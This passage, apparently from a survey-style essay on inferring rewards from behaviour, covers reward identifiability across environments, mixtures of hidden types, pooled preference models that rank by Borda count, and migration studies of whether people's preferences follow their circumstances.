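Liu and Lin study the same problem for competing firms, where the analyst also doesn't know how a rival affects a firm's payoff. Suppose a firm earns 10 on a route if it is alone and nothing if a rival is there too. If the rival enters half the time, the firm expects to earn 5, the same as if the route always paid 5 regardless of the rival. An analyst can separate these cases only by observing the firm against rivals that enter more or less often. Changing the dynamics doesn't separate them, and changing the rival's behaviour doesn't remove the ordinary shaping ambiguity, so the analyst needs both kinds of variation if payoffs can depend on the rival in any way.

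Liu and Lin calculate how many different patterns of rival behaviour are needed to restore the rank. With M states and B possible combinations of rivals' actions, the minimum is (MB − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up, and two sets of dynamics are also needed. For two states and one rival that either enters or stays out, the minimum is three patterns. It rises quickly with the number of rivals. With five such rivals and at least 32 states, the analyst needs 33 patterns, or only 7 if the rivals' effects on profit are additive.

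These patterns can be almost identical. A rival that enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three settings can satisfy the requirement, although the data would reveal almost nothing about its effect. Liu and Lin therefore study how fast precision is lost as the patterns converge. If rivals' behaviour differs across settings by an amount η, the effect of a single rival shows up in the firm's choices with a strength of at most order η. An effect that depends on two rivals being present together shows up only when both change their behaviour, so its strength is of order η². The amount of data required grows with the inverse square of the strength, so a tenfold drop in η means about 100 times as much data for a single rival's effect and 10,000 times as much for a joint effect. Neither more settings with the same small differences nor more varied dynamics changes these rates.

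Their simulations follow the pattern. The confidence interval for a payoff that depended on the rival was twice as wide as the interval for one that didn't when η was 0.6, and 25 times as wide when η was 0.05.

Liu and Lin then examined real data on American Airlines' decisions to serve routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019, with Southwest as the rival. The data cover 2,204 route-quarters (one route in one quarter) on 241 routes. They divided these into six groups by period and distance, to see whether differences in Southwest's behaviour between the groups could reveal how its presence affects American's payoffs. There were 48 unknown payoffs, and the rank was 42, five short of the 47 needed to identify them up to the usual constant.

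The confidence intervals were very wide, even though a rank of 42 looks close to success. American's observed choices spanned 8.9 units of log-odds, roughly the difference between entering 1% and 99% of the time. The confidence interval for the Southwest-related payoff difference that the design could measure best was 52.7 units wide. Narrowing that interval even to the 8.9-unit range of observed choices would take about 35 times as much information. Liu and Lin offer this figure as a benchmark, not as a count of extra routes to collect.

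The main reason is that Southwest was active in 95.4% of the route-quarters, so its behavior hardly varied. Its entry rate appeared to differ between groups, but the typical combination of group and state contained only eight observations, so much of the apparent difference was noise. Liu and Lin tried five ways of dividing up the data, and in three of them the differences were no larger than chance would produce. In the finest division, more than half the combinations contained no observations, yet the computed rank was 192 out of 240, so the rank alone would not have revealed the problem.

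### Letting the experimenter choose

An experimenter who can set the dynamics can create useful variation directly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an experimenter with complete control over where actions lead, and a person who always takes the best action. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in one state of a pair or switch to the other. Each experiment eliminates half of the remaining candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the person then chooses between staying there forever and taking a lottery that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. If the person takes the lottery, the experimenter lowers the probability of the best state in the next experiment, and otherwise raises it. The probability at which the person's choice changes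 gives that state's reward, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

The method searches all the states at the same time, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, fewer than 30 experiments are enough. But each experiment must reveal what the person would do in every state. The method also assumes that reward depends only on the state, so it cannot account for Ana liking or disliking the bus ride itself.

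The same paper calls this degree of control unrealistic and then considers an experimenter who can only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid. The method picks the maze that is expected to rule out the most rewards. Repeated experiments mattered a great deal here. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of some cell by more than 5, when the highest reward was 10.

The guarantees depend on whether the machine chooses its own tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a machine that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the machine does noticeably badly, the person shows it the right behaviour. If the machine chooses the tasks, it can learn the person's reward to within ε after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). If it doesn't choose them, there is no general guarantee that it will ever learn the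 reward, since the same task might come up every day. The number of mistakes is still limited, to order d² log(d/ε), because each correction rules out some of the remaining possible rewards. The machine therefore eventually stops making mistakes in the tasks it meets, though it may still be wrong about the reward.

Most experimenters fall between these extremes, with a limited list of environments and the means to collect only a few demonstrations. For instance, it costs a robotics lab less to change the weight of an object than to hire someone to handle it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. The method cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most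 about the most uncertain parts of the reward.

Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, however many environments there are. Errors in the reward shrink more slowly, as 1/√n, but the loss depends on their square. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person is soft-optimal with a known temperature. In an environment outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations are given, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward. The less informative of the two grid layouts in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* has this problem.

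In a test with 100 random mazes, actively choosing the maze achieved the same performance with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This active version skipped the initial cycling that the proof requires. The version that included it caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The method often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off all the goals but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal person wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary cell is worth more than another. Ben's bus that never left was informative for a similar reason.

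How much the choice of environment matters depends on which environments are available. In another test, Villin and colleagues used lists of ten environments and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones after 100 demonstrations. When the ten were about equally different, learning from just one gave a loss of 0.182, cycling through all ten gave 0.032, and active choice gave 0.029, so almost all of the benefit came from variety. When some of the ten were near-duplicates and others were unusual, the three losses were 0.244, 0.196 and 0.126, so active choice helped much more. An earlier method by Thomas Kleine Buening and co-authors (2024), which designs environments where the current estimate is likely to do worst, had a loss of 0.165. Villin and colleagues note that this earlier method has no theoretical guarantee and needs far more computation to pick each environment.

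### Circumstances that nobody chose

Human populations often resemble the airline data more than the mazes, because neighbours share many of their circumstances. Researchers can still choose whom to study. The principal angle, like the rank, depends only on the environments, so they can calculate in advance which two residents of a city would make the most informative pair. If every bus in the city runs between 97% and 100% of the time, even that pair will provide little information.

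A large enough data set can make up for the resulting lack of precision. Ben alone would need 2.7 million mornings, but about 7,400 people like him would provide that many in a year, and some travel records are far larger.

A larger sample, however, does not remove other differences that accompany the one the researcher wants to use. Liu and Lin's groups of routes differed in fuel prices and in the kinds of route they contained, as well as in what Southwest did. They point out that if groups contain different mixes of markets, the rival's average behaviour will differ between groups even if the rival treats each kind of market the same way in every group. This variation would look useful but would not identify anyone's payoff. In a city, the people with the worst bus service may also live further out, earn less or work different hours, and any of these could affect how they feel about a trip.

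When the useful difference is small, a tiny bundled difference is enough to overwhelm it. Suppose Ben finds the ride to town 2 duller than Ana does by 0.01, and the ride to town 1 nicer by the same amount. The correct value of t is 1. An observer who assumes that they share a reward gets t = 1.04 if Ben's bus runs half the time, but t = 3 if it runs 99% of the time. The reward with t = 3 fits both neighbours perfectly, and a longer record would only make the observer more confident in it.

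## Can behaviour show that people do not share a reward?

Cao et al. and Rolland et al. assume that the people they compare share a reward. If no reward solves the equations, at least one premise must be false.

Only three of the four equations for Ana and Ben were independent, so the fourth must be consistent with the others if the two neighbours share a reward. Economists call this an *overidentifying restriction*, a condition that is not needed to solve for the unknowns but that the data must satisfy if the model is right.

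We can see what the restriction says by writing out the log-odds of travelling:

log-odds of leaving town 1 = bonus for travelling from town 1 + pull of town 2

log-odds of leaving town 2 = bonus for travelling from town 2 − pull of town 2

The pull of town 2 is the discount factor times the reliability of the bus times the gap in long-run value. It differs between Ana and Ben, but it cancels when we add the two lines, leaving only the two travelling bonuses, which are part of the reward. So if Ana and Ben share a reward, the sum of their log-odds of travelling over the two towns must be the same for both. The sums are equal here, since 1/2 − 1/2 and 1/3 − 1/3 are both zero.

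### How many conditions are left over

With K people, |S| states and |A| actions, the policies supply K|S|(|A| − 1) numbers. A shared reward has |S||A| numbers, one of which is the usual constant. If the comparison identifies everything else, the number of restrictions is

K|S|(|A| − 1) − (|S||A| − 1)

For Ana and Ben, the number of restrictions is 4 − 3 = 1. A third neighbour raises it to 3, because each new person adds two observed numbers and no new part of the reward. Larger problems have many more restrictions, such as 201 for the two people on Rolland and colleagues' ten-by-ten grid with four actions.

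More generally, the number of restrictions is the number of equations minus the rank, so a comparison that reveals less about the reward tests the premises more thoroughly. If Ana and Ben had the same bus and the same patience, the rank would be 2, and the two remaining restrictions would require Ben to leave each town as often as Ana does. Watching Ben would then reveal nothing new about the reward, but any difference in their behaviour would count against the claim that they share it.

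Some of the earlier results relied on restrictions like these. They let the search by Yao and colleagues rule out wrong discount factors for three experts, and the consistency test for pooled shopping baskets follows the same logic.

### What a failure shows

Suppose Ben finds every trip more tiring than Ana does, which lowers his reward for travelling by 0.3 in both towns. His bus runs half the time. His log-odds are then 0.05 in town 1 and −0.65 in town 2, which add up to −0.6, while Ana's add up to 0, so no shared reward fits both. With 370 mornings recorded for each neighbour in each town, a standard statistical test would detect this difference about 80% of the time. The similarity of their buses hardly matters here, because the restriction does not depend on the buses.

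Now suppose that Ben has the same tastes as Ana but pays a fare that lowers his reward by 0.3, and the analyst doesn't know about the fare. Ben behaves as before, and the restriction fails by the same amount. The analyst learns that something is wrong but not whether Ben dislikes travelling or pays more for it. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what Ben will do if the company abolishes the fare.

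Liu and Lin make the same point about competing firms. If no common payoff fits the data, the firms' payoffs may differ, or some other part of the model may be wrong. They also note that when there are no more measurements than unknowns, some payoff always fits perfectly, so there is nothing to test.

Liu and Lin's airline data had 72 measurements, which gave more restrictions than they needed. They tried to explain American's choices by a payoff that was the same in all six groups of routes and did not depend on Southwest at all. The misfit was 87.5, below the rejection threshold of 106.0. They also could not reject the model under the other four ways of dividing the data. This is weak support for a common payoff, because the data were too noisy to reveal much. The result also depended on how they calculated the sampling error. A common shortcut, which estimates that error once instead of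 separately for each candidate payoff, gave a misfit of 120.9 and would have led them to reject the model. They describe the common payoff as an assumption they have not tested.

### Wrong answers that fit perfectly

Suppose Ana and Ben do share a reward and Ben's bus runs half the time, but the analyst thinks it runs a quarter of the time. The analyst's equations are

1/2 − t/2 = 1/3 − u/8

1/2 + t/2 = 1/3 + u/2

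with t and u again standing for Ana's and Ben's gaps in long-run value. Their only solution is t = 5/9 and u = 8/9. Staying in town 2 then beats staying in town 1 by 7/9 instead of 1, and travelling carries a bonus of 2/9 from town 1 and −2/9 from town 2. This reward is wrong, but it is unique and reproduces everything both neighbours do. The restriction cannot catch the mistake, because the reliability of the bus cancels out of it.

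A difference in what Ana and Ben want can go undetected in the same way. Suppose the analyst models the bus services correctly, but Ben values a day in town 2 at 1.2 more than a day in town 1, while Ana values it at 1 more. Neither cares about the ride. Ben's log-odds are now 0.4 and −0.4, which still add up to zero. The analyst finds a shared reward in which town 2 is better by only 0.8, with travelling bonuses of 0.2 and −0.2.

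The estimate of 0.8 is below both true values, although Ben likes town 2 more than the analyst supposes. He likes it enough to set out almost as often as Ana despite his unreliable bus. The analyst assumes that they want the same thing, and so concludes that the reliability of the bus matters little to both of them. That would make sense if they cared less about reaching town 2 and more about the ride, so the analyst infers that they do.

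In this example the inferred value of town 2 follows a simple formula, in which q is the reliability of Ben's bus:

inferred value = (Ana's value − q × Ben's value) / (1 − q)

With q = 1/2, this is twice Ana's value minus Ben's. Ben's value has a negative weight, so the more he likes town 2, the less the analyst thinks the two neighbours like it. Both weights grow in magnitude as the buses become more alike.

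| Ben's true value for town 2 (Ana's is 1) | Inferred value, Ben's bus runs half the time | Inferred value, Ben's bus runs 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | −18.8 |

A third neighbour can reveal that the neighbours do not all share a reward. Dan shares Ana's reward, and his bus runs a quarter of the time. His log-odds of leaving town 1 are 0.2, but the reward inferred from Ana and Ben predicts 0.32, so no single reward fits all three. The analyst still can't tell whose reward is different, because each pair is fitted perfectly by a different reward. Ana and Dan together imply that town 2 is better by 1, Ana and Ben by 0.8, and Ben and Dan by 1.4. The analyst would need more neighbours, or other information about one of these three, to choose between these rewards.

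### Sorting people into hidden types

An analyst can assume that the population contains a few types, each with its own reward, and try to work out the types from behaviour, instead of testing whether everyone shares a reward. Economists call this a *finite mixture model*.

Showing from behaviour that people do not share a reward requires repeated observations of the same people. Suppose there are two types of people, and each person answers yes or no once per period, with answers that are independent across periods given the person's type. Two periods of data give three numbers: how often people say yes in the first period, in the second, and in both. But there are five unknowns, which are the share of one type and each type's chance of saying yes in each period. With three periods, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns, and Peter Hall and Xiao-Hua Zhou proved in 2003 that this is enough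 for two types.

*Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) extends this reasoning to people who move between states. Each possible sequence of states adds its own conditions, so the number of conditions grows much faster than the number of unknowns. Three periods are enough if all types face the same dynamics, there are at least as many states as types, and the types respond differently enough to a change of state. The working-paper version, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2006), shows that six periods are enough if the dynamics also differ between types. Its theorems require that any action can lead to any state, which isn't true of Ana's perfectly reliable bus.

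These results recover each type's policy but not its reward. According to the working paper, the analyst then faces the same ambiguity as in a model without hidden types. To remove it, the analyst has to observe the same type in different environments and know that it is the same type. This is easiest if the same people move between environments. If different people live in each one, the analyst needs some basis for matching types across environments, because the theorems recover the types without labels.

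Liu and Lin examine what happens to precision once an analyst has separated the types. Each type must then be analysed using only its share of the data, so a type that makes up a tenth of the markets has a tenth of the observations. The results are least certain for the type that saw the least useful variation. The pooled data may look adequate even when there is far too little useful data on the type that matters.

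Averages can mislead an analyst who cannot separate the types. In one example, one neighbourhood has Ana's bus and another has Ben's, which runs half the time. In both, half the residents are indifferent between the towns, and the other half value a day in town 2 by 4 more than a day in town 1. Nobody cares about the ride, so every resident's log-odds of travelling add up to zero. But residents who prefer town 2 are rarely in town 1, so most observations there are of indifferent residents. An analyst who treats each neighbourhood as a single person therefore gets log-odds that add up to −0.77 with Ana's bus and −0.40 with Ben's.

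The restriction fails, and the residents do not all share a reward. But the two neighbourhoods contain the same mix of people, so an analyst would be wrong to conclude that residents of one want different things from residents of the other. Liu and Lin explain that choice probabilities averaged over types are usually not those of any single type, so the averages don't identify a common payoff.

### Grouping records by reward

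Machine-learning researchers have approached the problem by sorting records of behaviour into groups and inferring a reward for each group. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) do both at once in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. Their method starts with a random reward for each group and calculates how likely each record would be under each reward. It then refits each group's reward, giving more weight to the records that probably belong to that group, and repeats the two steps.

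In one test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used 12 routes taken by two simulated walkers across a small grid with puddles. One walker avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. They allowed for five groups, but the method found only two distinct policies, and the other three groups were copies of these. Some routes would have suited either walker, and the method divided each of these between groups instead of assigning it to one.

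In another test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, including avoiding collisions and hitting every car. The researchers then gave the method a short record of one style and measured how well it drove in that style. Sorting the earlier records into groups worked better than pooling or ignoring them.

This method needs less repetition than the economists' models, because a single long journey can reveal what the driver wants. But the analyst must know the dynamics, supply a short list of features from which to build every reward, and choose the maximum number of groups. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removes the last requirement with a statistical model that infers the number of groups from the data.

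The groups can be wrong if the analyst is wrong about people's circumstances. Suppose the analyst knows that neither Ana nor Ben cares about the ride, but wrongly thinks that both have a reliable bus. Ben would then seem to value town 2 at 2/3 and Ana at 1. Given enough data, the method would put them in separate groups, even though they have the same reward.

### Rewards made of common parts

People may also want different things for similar reasons. Commuters might all care about speed, cost and crowding but give them different weights. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to infer a separate reward for each person. The method assumes that each person's log-odds of choosing an action over a reference action are a weighted sum of a few common patterns. It learns the patterns from everyone's choices together and a set of weights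 for each person.

The method uses the common patterns to fill gaps in the record. If a commuter never visits a certain station, it can still predict what they would do there from their choices elsewhere and other people's choices at that station. Nobody has to visit every state, but the people who visit each state must at least be varied enough that together they reveal all the common patterns.

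Tran and colleagues make an assumption about people's choices instead of their rewards, so an analyst can check it against the data. They caution that the assumption may not hold even when people's rewards have common parts, since planning can turn simple differences in reward into complicated differences in behaviour.

However, common patterns do not remove the ambiguity in each person's reward. Everyone in this model faces the same dynamics and has the same discount factor, so there is no contrast like the one between Ana's and Ben's buses. Tran and colleagues instead remove the ambiguity by assuming that, in every state, the analyst knows some weighted average of the rewards for the available actions, and that this average is the same for everyone. One version of this assumption, that staying is worth zero in both towns, gave the wrong reward for Ana. If the assumption is wrong, observing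 more commuters will not correct the error.

Researchers who train language models have adopted a similar idea. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a method called low-rank reward modelling learns a small set of basic rewards from many people's judgements of the model's answers. A new person then needs to make only a few comparisons to reveal how much weight they give each basic reward.

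### What a pooled reward measures

Developers often fit one reward to everybody's judgements anyway. To train a chatbot, they show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers. The usual *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that people make these choices soft-optimally. Like one-off purchases, these choices don't require planning ahead, so the effect of disagreement is easier to see.

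Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people disagree and the data do not show who made which judgement, the fitted reward ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The fitted reward gives this ranking because it reproduces each response's overall win rate as closely as possible, and a higher reward means a higher predicted win rate.

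Suppose three of five residents rank the bus first, the train second and the taxi last. The other two rank the train first, the taxi second and the bus last. The bus wins 60% of its pairwise comparisons, the train 70% and the taxi 20%. A single reward fitted to all these comparisons therefore puts the train first, then the bus, then the taxi. None of the five has this ranking, and a majority prefers the bus to the train. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, warns of this outcome when one reward is fitted to judgements from many cultures.

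The ranking also depends on the options in the survey. Without the taxi, the bus beats the train by 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a known defect of Borda count is that it can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out another defect, that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three residents who like the bus claimed to prefer the taxi to the train, the train's win rate would fall to 40% and the bus would come first.

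Still, the Borda count averages each person's own win rates with no negative weights, so an option's count cannot fall when one person's win rate for it rises. The estimate from Ana and Ben, by contrast, fell when Ben's liking for town 2 rose. The difference arises because the five residents compare the same options in the same circumstances. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) also proves that if everyone prefers one option to another, the pooled reward ranks them the same way, as it does for the train and the taxi here.

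Comparisons may not contain enough information for the pooled reward to estimate the average reward. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it then raises the average reward by 1.2. If the low-income students gained only 2, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.4. If students always choose the response they prefer, 80% vote against mentioning the grant in both cases, so the data are identical.

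Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons, however many there are. They also found that the pooled ranking matches the average one if each person's reward for an option is the average plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The grant doesn't meet these conditions, because it matters far more to some students than to others.

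Later work has extended the negative result. Noisy choices carry some information about how strongly people feel, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the ranking by average reward still can't be learned without information about who made the choices. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three options and three kinds of query that a model can't tell apart. The option with the highest total reward is a good compromise, but it isn't the best for any single query. Because the data record only which option won each comparison, it loses to another option by 3 points to 4 under Borda count.

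These theorems assume unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real systems learn from a small sample of comparisons and must generalise to new prompts, which makes it harder to tell what rule they actually apply. Siththaranjan and colleagues used real judgements of chatbot responses, half about which response was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They fitted one reward to the pooled judgements, ignoring which question each judgement answered. On *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, this reward preferred a harmful response to a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a reward fitted only to the harmlessness judgements and 52% for one fitted only to the helpfulness judgements.

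They also tried to detect such disagreement with a method that fits a range of rewards to each response instead of a single number, then calculates how much of the variation comes from the responses themselves. In one version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements, but only 0.53 for the two together. The drop correctly indicated that the pooled data mixed different standards. But inconsistent answers from a single person would also lower the share, so a low value, like a failed restriction for Ana and Ben, shows that one reward does not explain the choices without showing why.

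To find out who disagrees, researchers need to know which choices came from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports a proof that separate pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of people and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Ranking three responses links several comparisons to one person, much as three periods of data do in the economists' models.

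## Do people's circumstances change what they want?

In the examples so far, any difference between what Ana and Ben wanted was unrelated to their buses, but in a real city the two might be related. If people with good buses tend to like town 2 more, an analyst who compares them with people with worse buses will attribute a difference to the buses that is partly due to people's preferences. The comparison must therefore also assume that a person's reward does not depend on the environment they live in.

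This premise can fail in two ways. In *sorting*, people choose environments that suit them. Someone who loves town 2 may pay more to live on a street with a reliable bus. In *formation*, the environment shapes what people want. Someone whose bus gets through every morning may make friends in town 2 and grow fond of it.

Suppose Ana values a day in town 2 at 1 more than a day in town 1, while Ben, whose bus runs half the time, values it at only 0.8 more. Neither cares about the ride. An analyst who assumes a shared reward and uses the previous section's formula infers that a day in town 2 is worth 2 × 1 − 0.8 = 1.2 more, which is higher than either true value, and that the ride there is worth −0.2. If being cut off from town 2 instead makes it more attractive to Ben, the inferred value is too low, as in that section's example.

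In the previous section, a third neighbour exposed a false shared reward, but adding more neighbours may not help if what people want depends on their circumstances. Suppose Dan's bus runs a quarter of the time and he values town 2 at 0.4. The false reward inferred from Ana and Ben then also fits Dan perfectly. It fits anyone who values town 2 at 1.2 − 0.2/q, where q is the fraction of the time their bus runs. Real tastes are unlikely to follow this curve exactly, but a rough match would be hard to detect in a short record.

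Sorting and formation produce the same record as long as nobody's circumstances change. They lead to different behaviour once the company repairs Ben's bus.

| Explanation of Ben's behaviour | Chance of leaving town 1 just after the repair | Same, years later |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward (the analyst's assumption) | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Sorting | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| Formation | 0.599 | 0.622 |

The last row assumes that a good bus eventually makes Ben as fond of town 2 as Ana is. Economists can look for similar patterns in people who move house. If their behaviour changes at once, it probably depends on the options, prices and people in the new place. Behaviour that stays the same at first depends on something the movers brought with them, and if it changes slowly over the years, the new place may be changing what they want.

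### What changes when people move

In 2010, care for the average member of Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, cost $14,423 in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. People in Miami may be sicker or want more treatment, or their doctors may order more of it. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2016) separates the patients' part from the doctors' by following people who moved. When someone moved from Miami to Minneapolis, their use of care would immediately fall to the Minneapolis level if the difference lay entirely with the doctors, and would not change if it lay entirely with the patients.

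The data cover a 20% sample of Medicare members over 65 from 1998 to 2008. When people moved between regions, their use of care changed that year by about half the difference between the two regions, with little systematic change before or after. In the model, patients account for 47% of the difference between high-use and low-use areas, and place accounts for the rest.

The patients' share ranged from 9% to 71% across types of care. It was large for preventive care and emergency visits, where patients have a lot of say, and smaller for scans and diagnostic tests, which doctors mostly decide on. An analyst who treated every scan as the patient's choice would therefore mistake local doctors' habits for what patients want.

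Only part of the 47% reflects what patients want, because sicker people need more care. Illness is hard to compare between regions because doctors in high-use areas record more diagnoses, which makes their patients look sicker in the records. Finkelstein and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how people's recorded health changed when they moved. If the remaining correlation between health and use of care is causal, health accounts for about half of the patients' share. Wants and unmeasured illness together would then account for the other half, a little under a quarter of the regional difference.

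Illness matters less when people choose between brands of the same product. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, combined data on purchases of packaged goods with records of where the buyers had lived, to compare people who faced the same current supply but had different pasts. Brand preferences explained 40% of the geographic variation in market shares. These preferences came from past experience and were highly persistent, so the brands someone grew up with can still affect what they want after they move.

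*Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality* (Allcott, Diamond and colleagues, 2019) examines why richer Americans buy healthier groceries than poorer ones. The researchers scored the healthiness of a household panel's purchases (about 61,000 households in most years). The top quarter by income scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than the bottom quarter. The researchers also studied what happened when a supermarket opened nearby, using all 6,721 openings in the United States from 2004 to 2016. They calculated that access to supermarkets explains at most 1.5% of the gap between rich and poor, although many policymakers blame a lack of good shops in poor neighbourhoods. Access explains so little partly because a new supermarket adds little to most people's options. Even households in postal areas without one already bought 85% of their groceries from supermarkets, usually by driving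 there.

Allcott and colleagues also followed households that moved. After moving to a new county, people closed at most 22% of the gap between the average healthiness of groceries in the old county and the new one. For moves between postal areas, they closed at most 10%. The researchers could observe most households for only a few years. They cite a 2018 study by Stefan Hut that found similarly small effects at first but a closer match with local diets in the long run. We would expect this pattern if places slowly form people's tastes.

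They also repeated part of the brand study with only Coke and Pepsi. When people moved to a county where Coke's share of purchases of the two drinks was 10 percentage points higher, Coke's share of their own purchases rose by only 1.6 points. That is about 16% of the difference between the counties in the first few years after the move.

The main regional difference in diet in India is between rice and wheat. At similar relative prices, people in Kerala ate 13 times as much rice as wheat, while people in Punjab ate 10 times as much wheat as rice. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, used surveys of 240,040 households from 1983 and 1987–88. The surveys recorded purchases of 169 foods and whether anyone in the household had moved from another state. Surveyors visited about ten households in each village or city block, so Atkin could compare migrants with neighbours who faced the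 same prices.

Migrants from rice-eating states bought more rice than their neighbours. If migrants had kept exactly their home state's usual mix of rice and wheat, a 10-percentage-point difference between two home states would have produced a 10-point difference between their migrants. The actual difference was 1.9 points when Atkin compared migrants with each other and 1.2 points when the comparison included locals. These figures probably understate how far each person kept their tastes, because prices had changed too and many households contained only one migrant.

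| Behaviour | Followed the place | Stayed with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Use of health care (Finkelstein and colleagues) | 53% | 47% |
| Brands of packaged goods (Bronnenberg and colleagues) | 60% | 40% |
| Healthiness of groceries, moves between counties (Allcott and colleagues) | at most 22% | at least 78% |
| Rice compared with wheat (Atkin) | 81–88% | 12–19% |

The rows measure different things over different periods, so their order means little. The columns also don't separate constraints from wants. The left column includes the influence of new neighbours, which could change what people want within weeks, and the right column includes illness and income.

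Still, every study found that people kept some of their wants when their circumstances changed. This is a problem when an analyst compares long-term residents of two places, though it helps when the analyst compares the same person before and after a move, as Rolland and colleagues suggested. Wants that change slowly will be almost the same in both environments. But the move must not coincide with some other change in what the person wants. Allcott and colleagues found that households moving to counties with healthier diets also tended to have rising incomes, and many of Atkin's migrants had moved to marry.

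### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named a 1983 book after the fable and used the story to explain *adaptive preferences*, wants that people adjust, without noticing, to what they can get. He distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately learning to be content with what one has. He also described the reverse, where people want things because they can't have them. Ben may be like the fox if he values town 2 at only 0.8 because his bus so often fails to turn up.

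The economist Amartya Sen argued that adaptive preferences make satisfied desires a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. People who have been poor or mistreated for a long time may learn to want very little, and will then seem better off than they are. In the bus example, suppose the company can run only one reliable bus and gives it to the street whose residents most want to reach town 2. Ana's street will get the bus, even if its residents want to go there more only because they have always had a good bus.

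The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed this argument further, described malnourished women in an Andhra Pradesh village without reliable clean water. They began to protest and demand better services only after a government programme taught them about their situation.

The women may instead have wanted to be healthy all along, but not known that their water was unsafe or that the government could do anything about it. If so, the programme changed what they knew, and their reward stayed the same. Skills and habits can also change behaviour without changing the reward. A day in town 2 is more fun for someone who knows where to go, and Ben may stay at home mainly because he always has. Some economists go further and assume that everyone has the same tastes, explaining differences in behaviour by this kind of accumulated knowledge and experience.

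The two readings have different practical consequences. If Ben doesn't know what town 2 has to offer, a leaflet might be enough to change his behaviour, but it won't be if he has stopped caring about the town.

Elster suggested that reversals could help to tell adaptation from learning. Suppose the company repairs Ben's bus, he grows fond of town 2, and the bus then breaks down again. His fondness should fade if it only followed availability, but he won't forget what he learned about the town, such as where the good cafés are. People who move away and later return could provide such a test. Finkelstein and colleagues left everyone who moved more than once out of their main analysis, although including them made little difference to the results. The test wouldn't separate an adaptive want from a habit, because both could fade.

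### Taste, knowledge or cooking skill?

During the Bengal famine of 1943, the authorities sent wheat and millet to people who normally ate rice. Atkin quotes an official inquiry that found wheat spoiling in grain stores because so few people would take it. They may have disliked wheat, or they may not have known how to cook it.

Atkin's surveys allow a better test, because keeping to a familiar diet can be costly. On average, migrants got 1.6% fewer calories than neighbours with the same food budget and similar households. The gap appeared only where the typical diet of the migrants' home state was an expensive source of calories at local prices. In those places, it reached 7.2% when both husband and wife were migrants. Among such couples, it was still 5.3% in households that were at least 500 calories per person per day below the official norm.

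The quarter of migrants whose home diet was best suited to local prices got 2.1% more calories than their neighbours. A general difference between migrants and locals, such as migrants being worse at shopping, could not easily explain why some migrants got more calories than locals and others got fewer.

Sorting could still affect the result if unusual people chose to migrate. Atkin therefore compared women who had crossed a state border to join their husbands at marriage with women who had moved between villages in the same state. These groups were more alike, but the average gap between them was still 1.2%.

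The gap could also arise because migrants don't know the local foods or how to cook them, so Atkin tested for this. If ignorance were the cause, the gap should shrink as migrants learn. The average gap did disappear among those who had arrived at least 20 years earlier, which seems to support this explanation. But long-term migrants whose home diet was poor value locally still got 1.7% fewer calories than their neighbours. The gap also remained when only one spouse was a migrant, even though the other could have explained the local foods and prices.

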